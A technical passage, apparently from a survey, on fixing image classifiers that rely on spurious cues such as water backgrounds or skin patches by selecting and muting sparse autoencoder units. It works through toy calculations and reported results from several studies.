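A unit's correlation with the cue is misleading if the cue also predicts the class in the labelled images. Suppose half the images show waterbirds and half show landbirds, with 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The correlation between bird type and background is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A unit that responds only to bird type, with an activation of 1 on every waterbird and 0 on every landbird, therefore also has a correlation of 0.9 with water.

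A real water unit could easily rank lower. If it responds to 80% of water backgrounds and no land backgrounds, its correlation with water is about 0.82. The rule would then mute the bird unit first, removing the information most needed for classification.

With the same number of images in each of the four groups, half of the waterbirds and half of the landbirds are on water. The pure bird unit's correlation with water falls to 0, while the water unit's stays at 0.82. The groups can differ in size as long as the cue is equally common in both classes.

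Selecting units by their difference in means has the same problem. In the actual Waterbirds training set, 85% of the birds on water backgrounds are waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those on land. A pure bird unit would therefore have a mean difference of 0.84 out of a possible 1. The CLIP study split the training set by cue and does not mention balancing the classes, so it may well have selected bird units on Waterbirds. Its test with misleading text avoided this problem by comparing ordinary photographs with copies that each had a word added, so the two sets differed only in the writing.

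DIAL's results on Waterbirds may also have benefited from balance. Yalavarthi and colleagues report accuracy on the test images, which are balanced. If they also ranked the units on those images, a pure bird unit would have had a mean difference near zero, provided the model sorted the backgrounds accurately.

Balancing can't separate features within a unit, so the composite unit in the earlier two-unit example would still correlate with water and might still be muted.

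### Labelling only one class

Ahsan and colleagues also avoided the problem another way, by ranking the units using images from a single class. If every labelled image shows a benign lesion, a unit that only indicates whether a lesion is benign can't correlate with the patch except by chance.

It can also save a lot of work, because patches are rare on malignant lesions in ISIC. To find 25 images with a patch, someone would have to look through about 50 random benign images, but about 5,000 malignant ones. The saving is smaller on Waterbirds because both classes have a rare background. Finding 25 waterbirds on land, or 25 landbirds on water, would take about 500 images of that class.

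For ResNet-50, labelling one class gave nearly the same accuracy as labelling both. But labels from one class aren't enough to tell whether a unit combines the cue with that class. The composite unit from the two-unit example has a correlation of 1 with water among waterbirds, but it is never active among landbirds and would not be selected if only they were labelled.

The choice of class therefore matters, but Ahsan and colleagues are inconsistent about which one they used for Waterbirds. They give it as waterbirds in their description of the experiment and in the results caption, but as landbirds in their discussion of the results. For a new dataset, it would be worth labelling a few images from the other class to check whether the selected units respond to the cue there too.

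Other properties can also correlate with the cue within one class. For example, if a hospital used coloured patches mainly on children, units that respond to children's moles would correlate with the patch even among benign lesions. Balancing the classes would not remove this correlation either.

### Units that respond to the other background

Ahsan and colleagues mute the units with the highest correlations, which seems to mean the most positive ones. If the cue label is 1 for water and 0 for land, water units correlate positively with the label and land units correlate negatively, so this rule mutes water units but not land units. The mean-difference rule in the CLIP study is one-sided in the same way.

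The missing land units matter because bamboo makes a waterbird look like a landbird, just as water makes a landbird look like a waterbird. Muting only the water units leaves the misleading evidence from the bamboo in place.

Ranking by absolute correlation selects both kinds. Vitry and colleagues use absolute values when they check their concepts against the known cue, reasoning that a negatively correlated concept contains the same information as a positively correlated one. Another solution is to run the one-sided rule twice, reversing the labels the second time. DIAL similarly chooses a set of units for each cue value and combines the sets. It also sorts by absolute score.

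A one-sided rule makes more sense for skin patches, because no particular object appears when a patch is absent. A unit with a strongly negative correlation might respond to skin or part of the lesion and weaken when the patch changes the network's overall response. Muting that unit could remove useful medical information. Absolute ranking therefore suits cues with two visible alternatives, such as land and water, better than cues that are either present or absent.

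### How many units to mute

Ahsan and colleagues muted 1% of the units in their main experiments, but they also tried other percentages with ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. Accuracy rose sharply at first and then stayed about the same until they had muted more than 70% of the units. They take this as evidence that the shortcut and the core features are well separated, and that choosing the percentage doesn't require a validation set.

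The long plateau is surprising because muting the top 70% of units should remove many of the pure bird units. On a balanced set, these have correlations near 0, so they should be in the middle of the ranking, between the water units at the top and the land units at the bottom. The remaining 30% may contain enough information about the bird, or a large share of the units may be dead or nearly always inactive, so that muting them changes nothing. Reporting how many of the muted units are ever active would help distinguish between these explanations.

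Dead units can also cause a programming error because their correlation is undefined. The Python library NumPy puts undefined values last when it sorts numbers from lowest to highest, so code that takes the last 1% of the sorted list would select dead units first and might not mute any cue units.

DIAL sets its cutoff as a share of the total score instead of a share of the units. It sorts the absolute scores from highest to lowest and selects units until their scores add up to at least a fraction α of the total. With four units scoring 5, 3, 1 and 1, α = 0.3 selects only the first, while α = 0.75 selects the first two. Yalavarthi and colleagues compared this method with selecting a fixed number of units, tuning both, and DIAL's method worked better. They suggest that a simple cue like a coloured patch may occupy fewer units than a land background.

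The best α still varied widely, from 0.1 on ISIC to 0.75 on Waterbirds with the smaller CLIP model. It was chosen without labels, by searching for the setting that made the repaired image vectors about equally similar to the texts for two opposing cue values, such as "male" and "female". This reduces one visible sign of the cue but doesn't directly check whether the classifier still recognises the class.

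In its experiment with misleading text, the CLIP study added a step to find units that the threshold had missed. The researchers also selected any unit whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with a selected unit. This cutoff is well above chance, since two random directions in a 768-dimensional space have a typical cosine of about 0.04. The final set contained 495 of the 49,152 units, or about 1%. This step could help when several units share a cue, but it could also select units for a core feature, because a core feature can point in a direction similar to the cue's.

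### False discoveries

With thousands of units and few labelled images, some units will correlate with the cue by chance. For 100 images, an unrelated unit's correlation typically varies by about 0.1 around zero. If an autoencoder had 4,096 units and none of them responded to the cue, a rule that always mutes the top 1% would still mute 41 units, most with correlations above roughly 0.23.

Strong cue units should still rank highest, because a correlation of 0.8 is far above the noise. But if the cue has only a few units, unrelated units could fill the rest of the quota. More labels help, since the same chance cutoff falls to about 0.08 with 800 images.

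In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied a statistical method called *knockoffs* to this problem. The method creates an artificial copy of each unit whose activations have the same relationships with the other units but contain no extra information about the label. A model then predicts the label from the real units and the copies together. If a real unit gets a much larger weight than its copy, that is evidence of a genuine association between the unit and the label.

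Let $\beta_j$ be the weight of the real unit and $\tilde\beta_j$ that of its copy. The score is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

For an unrelated unit, the copy is as likely to win as the original, so positive and negative scores are equally likely. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. Let $P(t)$ be the number of units that score $t$ or more, and $N(t)$ the number that score $-t$ or less. The method finds the smallest threshold $t$ for which

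$$1 + N(t) \le q\,P(t)$$

and selects the $P(t)$ units at or above it. Here $q$ is the target for the average share of false discoveries.

Enkhbayar tested 512 of the most active units from an autoencoder for the language model Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. With $q = 0.1$, the method selected 129 units, so at most 11 units could have had equally extreme negative scores.

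The guarantee depends on copies that accurately imitate the units. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, but a sparse unit's activations are often zero and never negative, so the actual share of false discoveries could be higher than 10%. The other 383 units could also still be connected to sentiment, contrary to Enkhbayar's conclusion, since the method may have lacked enough evidence to select them.

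Knockoffs would also be difficult to use in the repair by Ahsan and colleagues, who had at most 800 labelled images. Enkhbayar's version needs more labelled examples than units, so it would have to start from a shortlist of units. A more basic problem is that knockoffs test whether a unit adds information beyond all the others. If two units respond to the same patches, either may look redundant, but both need to be muted.

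A simpler check is to shuffle the cue labels within each class many times and record the highest correlation across all units after each shuffle. A unit whose real correlation is higher than 95% of these values is unlikely to be correlated with the cue by chance. This works even with more units than images. Another option is to select units on one set of images and test them on another. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) does this to rank and evaluate a vision-language model's sparse units in a study of construction-site photographs. Neither check can establish that a unit is safe to mute, since a composite unit can have a genuine correlation with the cue.

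### Letting people choose the units

All the correlation rules fail if the cue and the class always appear together. There are then no counterexamples to label, and a pure cue unit and a pure class unit have the same correlation with the cue. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, dealt with this case by having people judge which units were relevant to the task. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

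1. Estimate how much each sparse unit affects the classifier's performance and make a shortlist of the most influential ones.
2. Look at the texts that activate each unit and the words it promotes, and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Mute the units judged irrelevant.
4. If necessary, retrain the head on the original data with those units muted.

They tested it on short biographies, with a classifier that had to distinguish professors from nurses. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women. For Pythia-70M, they judged 55 of the 67 shortlisted units irrelevant. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, they judged 43 of 46 irrelevant. The table gives accuracy on a balanced test set with men and women in both professions.

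| Repair | Pythia, overall | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, overall | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Mute random units | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| Mute units chosen by people | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Mute units chosen by people, retrain head | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Mute units chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 56.7% |
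| Mute neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 5.6% |
| Train head on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

Choosing units by human judgement worked about as well as choosing those that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set, a method that requires labels SHIFT doesn't use. Retraining after muting also worked, even though gender still predicted profession perfectly in the training data, so muting must have removed most of the usable information about gender. Marks and colleagues gave up on having people choose neurons because almost none of the neurons were interpretable.

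However, the test was too easy to show that sparse autoencoders were necessary. A later replication with Pythia-70M deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies before training a linear classifier on the model's activations. The classifier reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining. But it used an earlier layer than SHIFT did, and at SHIFT's layer its overall accuracy was only 86.5%. Muting only the ten selected units closest to the input words gave 72.3% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 58.5% for muting the other 45. Much of SHIFT's success therefore seems to have come from removing individual gendered words.

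SHIFT can still reveal a cue that nobody had thought of, whereas deleting words requires knowing which ones to delete. It may also work better on cues that don't depend on particular words, but that needs testing on harder tasks.

Researchers have since automated the choice of units in a benchmark called Spurious Correlation Removal, which *Aligned Training* (2026) uses to compare autoencoders. In the version described in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), a linear probe trained on the cue replaces the human judge, and the units with the highest attribution to the probe are muted. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that muting recovers:

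$$\frac{A_{\text{muted}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended label. Applying the same formula to the overall accuracies for human-chosen units, without retraining, gives 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma.

For an image classifier, people could judge units by their most activating images and saliency maps, starting with the units that affect the logits most. Painting out the patches before training would be the closest equivalent to deleting gendered words, and it needs no autoencoder. But it is less reliable for images, because Nauta and colleagues' retrained classifier still missed many cancers when they pasted patches into the test photographs.

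## Muting the chosen units

With the units chosen, muting is a short calculation on one activation vector. A toy bird classifier with invented numbers shows all of it. It has two penultimate neurons and a single logit, and a positive logit means waterbird. Its autoencoder has four units:

| Unit | Direction | Activation when present | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Waterbird" | (0.8, 0.6) | 2 | +1.2 |
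| "Landbird" | (−0.8, −0.6) | 2 | −1.2 |
| "Water" | (−0.6, 0.8) | 3 | +1.5 |
| "Land" | (0.6, −0.8) | 3 | −1.5 |

The head weights are (0.18, 0.76). The decoder's constant vector $b_d$ is (5, 5), which adds 4.7 to the logit. The head's constant of −4.7 cancels this. For now, the reconstruction is perfect.

A photograph of a landbird on water produces the vector (1.6, 6.2). The head scores it 0.18 × 1.6 + 0.76 × 6.2 − 4.7 = +0.3, so the classifier mistakes the bird for a waterbird. The repair then works as follows:

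1. Encode. Subtracting $b_d$ leaves (−3.4, 1.2). Its projection is 2 on the "landbird" direction and 3 on the "water" direction. On the other two directions it is −2 and −3, so ReLU sets those units to 0.

2. Mute. Set "water" and "land" to 0. "Land" was already inactive, so only "water" changes.

3. Decode. The decoder adds up what is left: (5, 5) + 2 × (−0.8, −0.6) = (3.4, 3.8).

4. Classify. The unchanged head gives 0.18 × 3.4 + 0.76 × 3.8 − 4.7 = −1.2, which is a landbird.

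Both neurons changed, because each carries some of the water and some of the bird.

### The change in the logit

Muting a unit removes its contribution to the logit, $h_j\,(w_c \cdot u_j)$. For a set $K$ of muted units, the logit for class $c$ therefore changes by

$$\Delta \ell_c = -\sum_{j \in K} h_j\,(w_c \cdot u_j)$$

For "water" this is −3 × 0.5 = −1.5, which changes the landbird's score from +0.3 to −1.2. Anyone with the stored activations can therefore calculate the effect of muting any set of units without rerunning the network.

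The formula is exact because the head is linear, so the gradient of a logit is just the list of head weights. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) use a more general version for language models, which approximates the effect as the change in the activations times the gradient of the output. When they zeroed single units, this approximation predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of the cases where there was any effect.

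Here are the toy scores for all four groups:

| Group | Before | Mute "water" and "land" | Mute "water" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Waterbird on land | −0.3 (wrong) | +1.2 | −0.3 (wrong) |
| Landbird on water | +0.3 (wrong) | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Landbird on land | −2.7 | −1.2 | −2.7 |

Muting both background units corrects both errors. Muting only "water", as a one-sided ranking rule would, corrects the landbird but not the waterbird on land, because "water" was not active in that picture. Worst-group accuracy in the toy example would therefore stay at 0%.

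Muting also lowers the scores of the groups that were already classified correctly, from 2.7 to 1.2, because the background had been raising them. If a waterbird on water is badly lit and its shape contributes −0.2 instead of +1.2, muting lowers its score from +1.3 to −0.2.

### Two ways back to the classifier

Real autoencoders don't rebuild the vector perfectly. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* writes the original vector as the rebuilt one plus an error term, $x = \hat{x} + e$. This leaves two vectors that could go to the head after muting:

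$$\tilde{x} = \hat{x} - \sum_{j \in K} h_j u_j \qquad\text{or}\qquad x' = x - \sum_{j \in K} h_j u_j = \tilde{x} + e$$

Ahsan and colleagues replace the original vector with the one rebuilt after muting, which discards the autoencoder's reconstruction error $e$. Another method subtracts the muted units' contributions from the original vector, which keeps the error. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) does this for vision encoders, and Guo and colleagues also keep the error when they edit language models. The two methods' logits for class $c$ differ by $w_c \cdot e$, where $w_c$ is the classifier's weight vector for that class.

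That difference can be substantial. Li's autoencoders left about 10% of the variance unexplained in a middle layer of one vision encoder and in a late layer of another.

Shrinkage affects both ways of muting a unit. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.7, the toy's "landbird" activation falls from 2 to 1.65 and its "water" activation from 3 to 2.65. Muting "water" and using the rebuilt vector gives a score of −0.99, which reflects the weakened landbird activation. Subtracting "water" from the original vector keeps landbird at full strength but removes only 2.65 of the 3 units of water, which gives −1.025. The two scores are nearly the same in this example.

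On skin photographs, the choice could matter more, because subtraction keeps the faint signs of cancer and the faint patches that rebuilding loses.

### A control with nothing muted

If nothing is muted, subtraction returns the original vector, so any change in accuracy must come from muting. The rebuilt vector differs from the original even then. Compared with the original classifier, its total effect on the logit is

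$$-\,w_c \cdot e \;-\; \sum_{j \in K} h_j\,(w_c \cdot u_j)$$

and a comparison of accuracy before and after the repair mixes the two terms.

The first term alone can look like a successful repair. Suppose the autoencoder rebuilt the birds perfectly but only three-quarters of the background. The background's contribution would then fall from ±1.5 to ±1.125, below the bird's ±1.2, and the network would classify all four groups correctly with no units muted. Darbinyan and colleagues suspected this kind of lossy compression in their own autoencoder.

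A test therefore needs three accuracies: that of the original classifier, that with rebuilt vectors and nothing muted, and that with rebuilt vectors and the cue units muted. Ahsan and colleagues don't report the second. Their accuracy on Waterbirds with ResNet-50 did rise sharply as they muted the first few units, which suggests that muting accounts for some of the gain, because accuracy would have stayed flat if the gain came only from reconstruction.

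Reconstruction quality seems to matter for DIAL, the method by Yalavarthi and colleagues, which also works on rebuilt vectors. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.5% to 49.3% to 68.5% as the autoencoder's reconstruction error fell from 0.44 to 0.075 to 0.019. On CelebA, errors from 0.012 to 0.44 made almost no difference. The Waterbirds result may partly reflect other differences between the autoencoders, since the first appears to be a BatchTopK model and the second appears to have been trained only on Waterbirds.

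Their paper is also inconsistent about which vector the method repairs. As described, the method subtracts from the rebuilt vector, but the procedure for choosing the settings subtracts from the original.

### Replacing a unit with its mean

Zero isn't the only value a muted unit could take. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes zero as an arbitrary choice that can push a network far outside its usual range of activations. One alternative is the unit's mean activation $m_j$ over many images, which changes the logit by

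$$\Delta \ell_c = \sum_{j \in K} (m_j - h_j)\,(w_c \cdot u_j)$$

Compared with zeroing the units, setting them to their means adds $\sum_{j \in K} m_j\,(w_c \cdot u_j)$, which is the same for every image. With a linear head, replacing the units with any constants therefore removes the same information, and the choice of constants only moves the decision threshold. This also applies to the method in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), which optimises the constant instead of using the mean.

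The threshold can still matter. In the Waterbirds training set, 26% of the images have a water background and 74% have land. Setting the toy's background units to their means over that set would add the same mostly-land background score, about −0.72, to every image. Waterbirds would score +0.48 and landbirds −1.92, so a waterbird with a slightly unclear shape would be misclassified. If the means were taken over balanced backgrounds, they would cancel out and give the same scores as zeroing.

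Zero also makes more sense for a sparse unit than for an ordinary neuron, because a sparse unit is inactive on most images. If a unit represents a coloured patch, setting it to zero means there is no patch, whereas setting it to its mean would add a weak patch to every photograph. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that even in ordinary convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting parts of the network to zero did much less damage than setting them to their means.

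Every image has either a water or a land background, whereas only some images contain patches. Muting both the water and land units therefore leaves a representation of a bird with no background, which never occurs in training. A linear head only adds up what remains, but if the muting happened in an earlier layer, the later layers might respond unpredictably.

### Removing a whole direction

Yalavarthi and colleagues remove everything that lies along the chosen units' directions, regardless of which units put it there. They build a matrix $Q$ whose columns are at right angles, have length 1 and span the same space as those directions. The repaired vector is

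$$\hat{x}_{\text{clean}} = \hat{x} - \gamma\, Q Q^{\top} \hat{x}$$

where $QQ^{\top}\hat{x}$ is the part of the rebuilt vector inside that space and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the share to remove.

Before building $Q$, the method weights each direction by its similarity to the average direction and drops those with the lowest weights. Rescaling a direction doesn't change the space it spans, so the weights only affect which directions are dropped.

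In the toy classifier, "water" and "land" point in opposite directions along the same line, so projecting out the "water" direction removes both. This corrects both errors even if the ranking has found only one of the units. Projection would also weaken an unselected unit, such as one for reeds or webbed feet, if its direction overlapped with "water".

In experiments by Yalavarthi and colleagues, projection worked much better than zeroing the same units. They think this is because zeroing leaves behind cue units that the selection missed. They acknowledge that projection can damage useful features close to the spurious ones. They compared the two methods on CLIP without a trained head, so the result may not hold for a classifier with one.

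The number of units muted also matters. Zeroing 1,311 units, or 1% of the largest dictionary considered earlier for a ResNet-50, might change little, since most would be inactive on any one image. But projecting out 1,311 independent directions would leave only 737 of the 2,048 dimensions for every image.

Removing only part of the component limits the damage. DIAL used $\gamma$ = 0.9 on Waterbirds but only 0.2 on ISIC. Partial removal can be enough when the cue only slightly outweighs the core feature. In the toy example, any $\gamma$ above 0.2 brings the background's contribution below the bird's.

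Projection needs a reference value too, because it also removes whatever the constant $b_d$ contributes along the direction. In the toy, this lowers every score by 0.5. P-ClArC, an earlier method that uses one direction per cue, sets the component to its average on images without the cue. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, give the formula as

$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - v v^{\top}(x - \bar{x}^{-})$$

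where $v$ is the cue's direction and $\bar{x}^{-}$ is the average vector for images without it. This suits a patch, since the average image without one shows plain skin. With water as the cue, however, the images without it all show land. The formula would give every toy image a land background and misclassify all the waterbirds.

In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Barbalau, Paduraru and colleagues (2025) question using decoder directions at all. They instead project out a unit's encoder weights, which determine what it responds to, not its decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the rebuilt vector. The unit's input is then the same for every image. The two methods are equivalent in the toy, where each unit's encoder weights equal its decoder direction, but the two can differ in a trained autoencoder.

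### Subtracting and rescaling

Vitry and colleagues subtract their selected concepts from the original activations, so they keep the part that their factorization failed to rebuild. They then stretch the result back to its original length:

$$x' = x - \sum_{k \in K} h_k u_k, \qquad x'' = x'\,\frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\lVert x' \rVert}$$

Rescaling restores the length the vector lost in the subtraction. With a linear head, multiplying the vector by a positive number scales all the evidence equally, so it can change the decision only through the head's constants. In the toy example, muting "water" shortens the landbird's vector from 6.40 to 5.10. Stretching it back to 6.40 leaves the decision narrowly correct but raises the score from −1.2 to −0.3, because the stretch multiplies the 4.7 from $b_d$ but not the head's −4.7.

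On Waterbirds, the method raised a ResNet-18's worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen concepts, with the same rescaling, gave 43.7%. The gain therefore depends on which concepts are suppressed, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rescaling.

### Editing the head instead

Projection can also be built into the head permanently. Removing a direction from the activations gives the same logits as removing it from the weights:

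$$w_c \cdot (x - QQ^{\top}x) = (w_c - QQ^{\top}w_c) \cdot x$$

Projecting the "water" direction out of the toy's head weights changes them from (0.18, 0.76) to (0.48, 0.36), which is exactly along the bird direction. The classifier can then run without the autoencoder. Muting can't be built into the head weights this way, because whether a unit is active after the ReLU depends on the image.

SALVE, Flovik's method, makes a different permanent edit. For a chosen unit $l$, it reduces the head's weight on each neuron $i$ according to how much the unit's direction uses that neuron:

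$$w'_{c,i} = w_{c,i}\,\max\left(0,\; 1 - \alpha\,|u_{l,i}|\right)$$

The strength $\alpha$ is adjustable, and replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the unit instead. The edit affects every feature that shares those neurons. Muting "water" in the toy with $\alpha$ = 1 cuts the evidence from a water background by 84%, but also cuts the evidence from the bird by 75%. The head's constant stays at −4.7 while the contribution from $b_d$ drops to 1.12, so the classifier labels every image a landbird. The toy is an extreme case because it has only two neurons, and a direction in a real network is spread over hundreds.

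Flovik designed the edit mainly to suppress whole classes, but it can also affect other classes. For example, weakening the "tower" unit slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, and strengthening it lowered accuracy. Flovik concludes that the network had learned to treat towers as evidence against chain saws. Muting can have similar effects, because a unit contributes to the logit of every class whose weights overlap with its direction.

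Flovik also tested *activation steering*, which adds a fixed multiple of a unit's direction to the vector of every image. It suppressed classes about as well as the weight edit, but it would not help with the toy's errors, because it shifts every score by the same amount and the two wrong scores need to move in opposite directions.

### Treating only suspect images

Any of these edits can harm images that the classifier already gets right. DIAL therefore repairs only suspect images, which it chooses with the same resemblance and nearest-neighbour checks as DIAL+. Yalavarthi and colleagues compared this selective repair with repairing every image. The table gives worst-group accuracy for both.

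| Model and data | No repair | All images | Suspect images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 31.93% | 51.56% | 69.18% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, Waterbirds | 41.37% | 50.31% | 52.82% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, CelebA | 73.35% | 84.82% | 85.15% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, CelebA | 78.89% | 81.67% | 83.42% |

Selecting images added 17.6 points in the first row but less than 3 in each of the others. The last column also mixes two methods, since its figures match DIAL in the second row and DIAL+ in all the others.

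The selection compares each image with many others, so a hospital would need to keep a reference collection to check a single new photograph. It could also miss the most serious errors. If a patch made a cancer look thoroughly benign to the network, the image and its neighbours would resemble other images predicted benign, so the repair would not change it.

Bareeva and colleagues tested three simpler conditions with P-ClArC. They corrected an image only if the classifier predicted a class associated with the artefact, only if a detector found the artefact, or only if both were true. The artefacts were band-aids, skin markers and light reflections in ISIC 2019. The table gives overall accuracy on clean images and on a test set with a reflection pasted onto every image.

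| Images corrected | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, reflections | VGG16, clean | VGG16, reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 50.1% | 79.5% | 20.1% |
| All | 61.0% | 45.1% | 63.8% | 56.8% |
| Associated class predicted | 83.3% | 59.5% | 78.2% | 47.7% |
| Artefact detected | 83.0% | 46.2% | 79.2% | 27.6% |
| Both | 83.0% | 50.3% | 79.2% | 27.4% |

The ResNet-18 lost more than 22 points on clean photographs when every image was corrected. Correcting only the images that met a condition avoided nearly all of that loss, whichever condition was used. The direction for reflections also responded to pale skin and white patches, so removing it from every image took away information that the classifier needed. With VGG16, an older convolutional network, correcting every image worked best when all the images had reflections, because the detector missed some of them and left those uncorrected.

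Muting a sparse patch unit affects only the images on which it is active, since setting an inactive unit to zero changes nothing. Subtracting the muted units' contributions from the original vector therefore leaves the vector unchanged for most clean images, provided the units respond only to the cue. Rebuilding the vector, however, changes it for every image. A simple remedy would be to pass the original vector to the head whenever none of the muted units is active.

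### What muting leaves behind

Muting removes only what the selected units contain, so the cue can still affect the decision through other units. How much this matters depends on the strength of the core feature. If "water" were split between two units contributing 0.9 and 0.6, muting the first would leave 0.6, and the toy landbird would score −0.6 and be classified correctly. Another landbird whose shape contributed only −0.5 would still be misclassified. Worst-group accuracy can therefore rise a lot while the classifier still uses the cue.

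Muting one unit is sometimes enough. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports tests on ImageNet classes with known spurious cues, such as graffiti on freight cars. Muting a single unit identified from a single image did nearly as well as a method that analyses all the training images of the class, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

A unit's direction doesn't show how much of a cue would be removed by muting the unit. Li muted units in autoencoders for two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, then muted each unit's closest match in an autoencoder trained with a different seed. Li counted the two changes to the encoder's output as equivalent if the squared difference between them was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Only 12% to 70% of pairs met this criterion, depending on the encoder, the layer and the number of units.

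The reason is easiest to see in the layer where the muting takes place. There, the same measure of difference is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ measures how closely the units' activations match across the images, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Two units with identical directions and equal strength but $\rho$ = 0.8 give 0.4, well above the limit of 0.25. Both remove the same thing when active, but they are active in partly different places. Copying a list of cue directions from one autoencoder to another is therefore not enough, and the muted units need checking on images that contain the cue.

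The error term can also carry the cue. Subtracting the muted units from the original vector leaves the error unchanged, so the head still receives it, including any patch too faint to activate a unit. One can check for this with the labelled images already used for the ranking. If the average of $w_c \cdot e$ differs between benign lesions with and without a patch, the error term still carries patch information.

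Merged units are the hardest case, because muting removes the core feature together with the cue. Vitry and colleagues may have encountered this with coloured handwritten digits. Suppressing the concepts they identified lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 23.0% when they searched for concepts on images with the same colour bias as the training set, and to 15.0% when they used unbiased images. Random suppression lowered it further, to 11.1% and 4.6% respectively, so the method had found concepts that were safer to remove than most. They attribute the drop to colour and digit shape sharing directions, so that removing one also removed part of the other. Projecting out those directions would have the same problem, since it removes at least as much as muting does.

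## Group accuracy in fine-tuned classifiers

Ahsan and colleagues ran the most direct test of muting sparse units. They took an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned every layer on ISIC or Waterbirds, and trained an autoencoder on the penultimate activations. They ranked the units with 25, 50, 100 or 200 labelled images per group, muted the top 1%, and tested on 100 other images from each group, using three random seeds throughout.

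The table gives worst-group accuracy. DFR refits the head on balanced groups, and SUBG trains on groups cut to equal size. In the last column, the labelled images came from only one of the two classes.

| Network and data | Labels per group | No repair | DFR | SUBG | Muting | Muting, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ISIC | 25 | 33.5% | 20.6% | 27.7% | 74.9% | 74.3% |
| | 50 | 33.5% | 30.3% | 38.4% | 74.8% | 74.2% |
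| | 100 | 33.5% | 58.4% | 61.6% | 74.6% | 74.3% |
| | 200 | 33.5% | 73.0% | 58.1% | 74.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 25 | 67.9% | 78.4% | 59.0% | 83.3% | 81.8% |
| | 50 | 67.9% | 80.6% | 61.6% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
| | 100 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 56.1% | 82.9% | 83.5% |
| | 200 | 67.9% | 83.4% | 76.2% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 25 | 38.6% | 47.0% | 45.2% | 52.8% | 51.6% |
| | 50 | 38.6% | 52.2% | 53.1% | 54.1% | 53.5% |
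| | 100 | 38.6% | 58.4% | 59.7% | 56.5% | 55.1% |
| | 200 | 38.6% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 58.9% | 57.1% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 25 | 20.2% | 58.4% | 53.1% | 41.2% | 45.6% |
| | 50 | 20.2% | 56.0% | 67.1% | 48.1% | 45.5% |
| | 100 | 20.2% | 58.2% | 71.6% | 50.7% | 49.5% |
| | 200 | 20.2% | 57.0% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 47.4% |

Muting beat the unrepaired classifier in all 16 rows. With labels from all four groups, it also beat both other repairs in nine rows, though by under 5 points in five of them. Three of the four larger wins came from ResNet-50 on ISIC. Much of the evidence for muting therefore comes from one network and one dataset.

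### ResNet-50

On ISIC, 25 labelled images per group were enough to raise accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch from 33.5% to 74.9%. DFR made the classifier worse with 25 or 50 images per group and needed 200 to come close.

The gain doesn't seem to have come at the expense of the other groups. The mean over all four rose from 71.6% to 83.0%, so the other three averaged 84.3% before muting and 85.7% after. One of the three could still have dropped a lot. Scores of 95%, 92% and 70% would give the same average, and the group at 70% would then be the real worst group. The reported worst-group figure wouldn't show this, because Ahsan and colleagues always report malignant lesions with a patch as the worst group on ISIC.

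On Waterbirds, muting with 25 labels per group raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 83.3% and mean accuracy from 82.7% to 90.8%. DFR reached 78.4% worst-group accuracy with the same labels and matched muting at 100 labels per group.

The rise in mean accuracy adds up to 32.4 points over the four groups, but no single group had more than 32.1 points left to gain, so at least two groups must have improved. This is odd because, in the toy bird classifier, muting the units for only one background helped only one group. Either the ranking picked up units for both backgrounds, or something other than muting also helped.

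### AlexNet

Muting fails most clearly for AlexNet on Waterbirds. With 200 labels per group, muting raised worst-group accuracy from 20.2% to 50.3%, but SUBG reached 72.1%. Ahsan and colleagues describe their results as largely consistent across models and datasets, which is hard to reconcile with these four rows.

Part of the problem is probably in the layers before the autoencoder. DFR uses the same penultimate activations and never exceeded 58.4%, even though it could reweight every neuron. SUBG, as Idrissi and colleagues use it, trains the whole network, so it can learn better features. If AlexNet's penultimate layer represents the birds poorly, muting units will not fix that.

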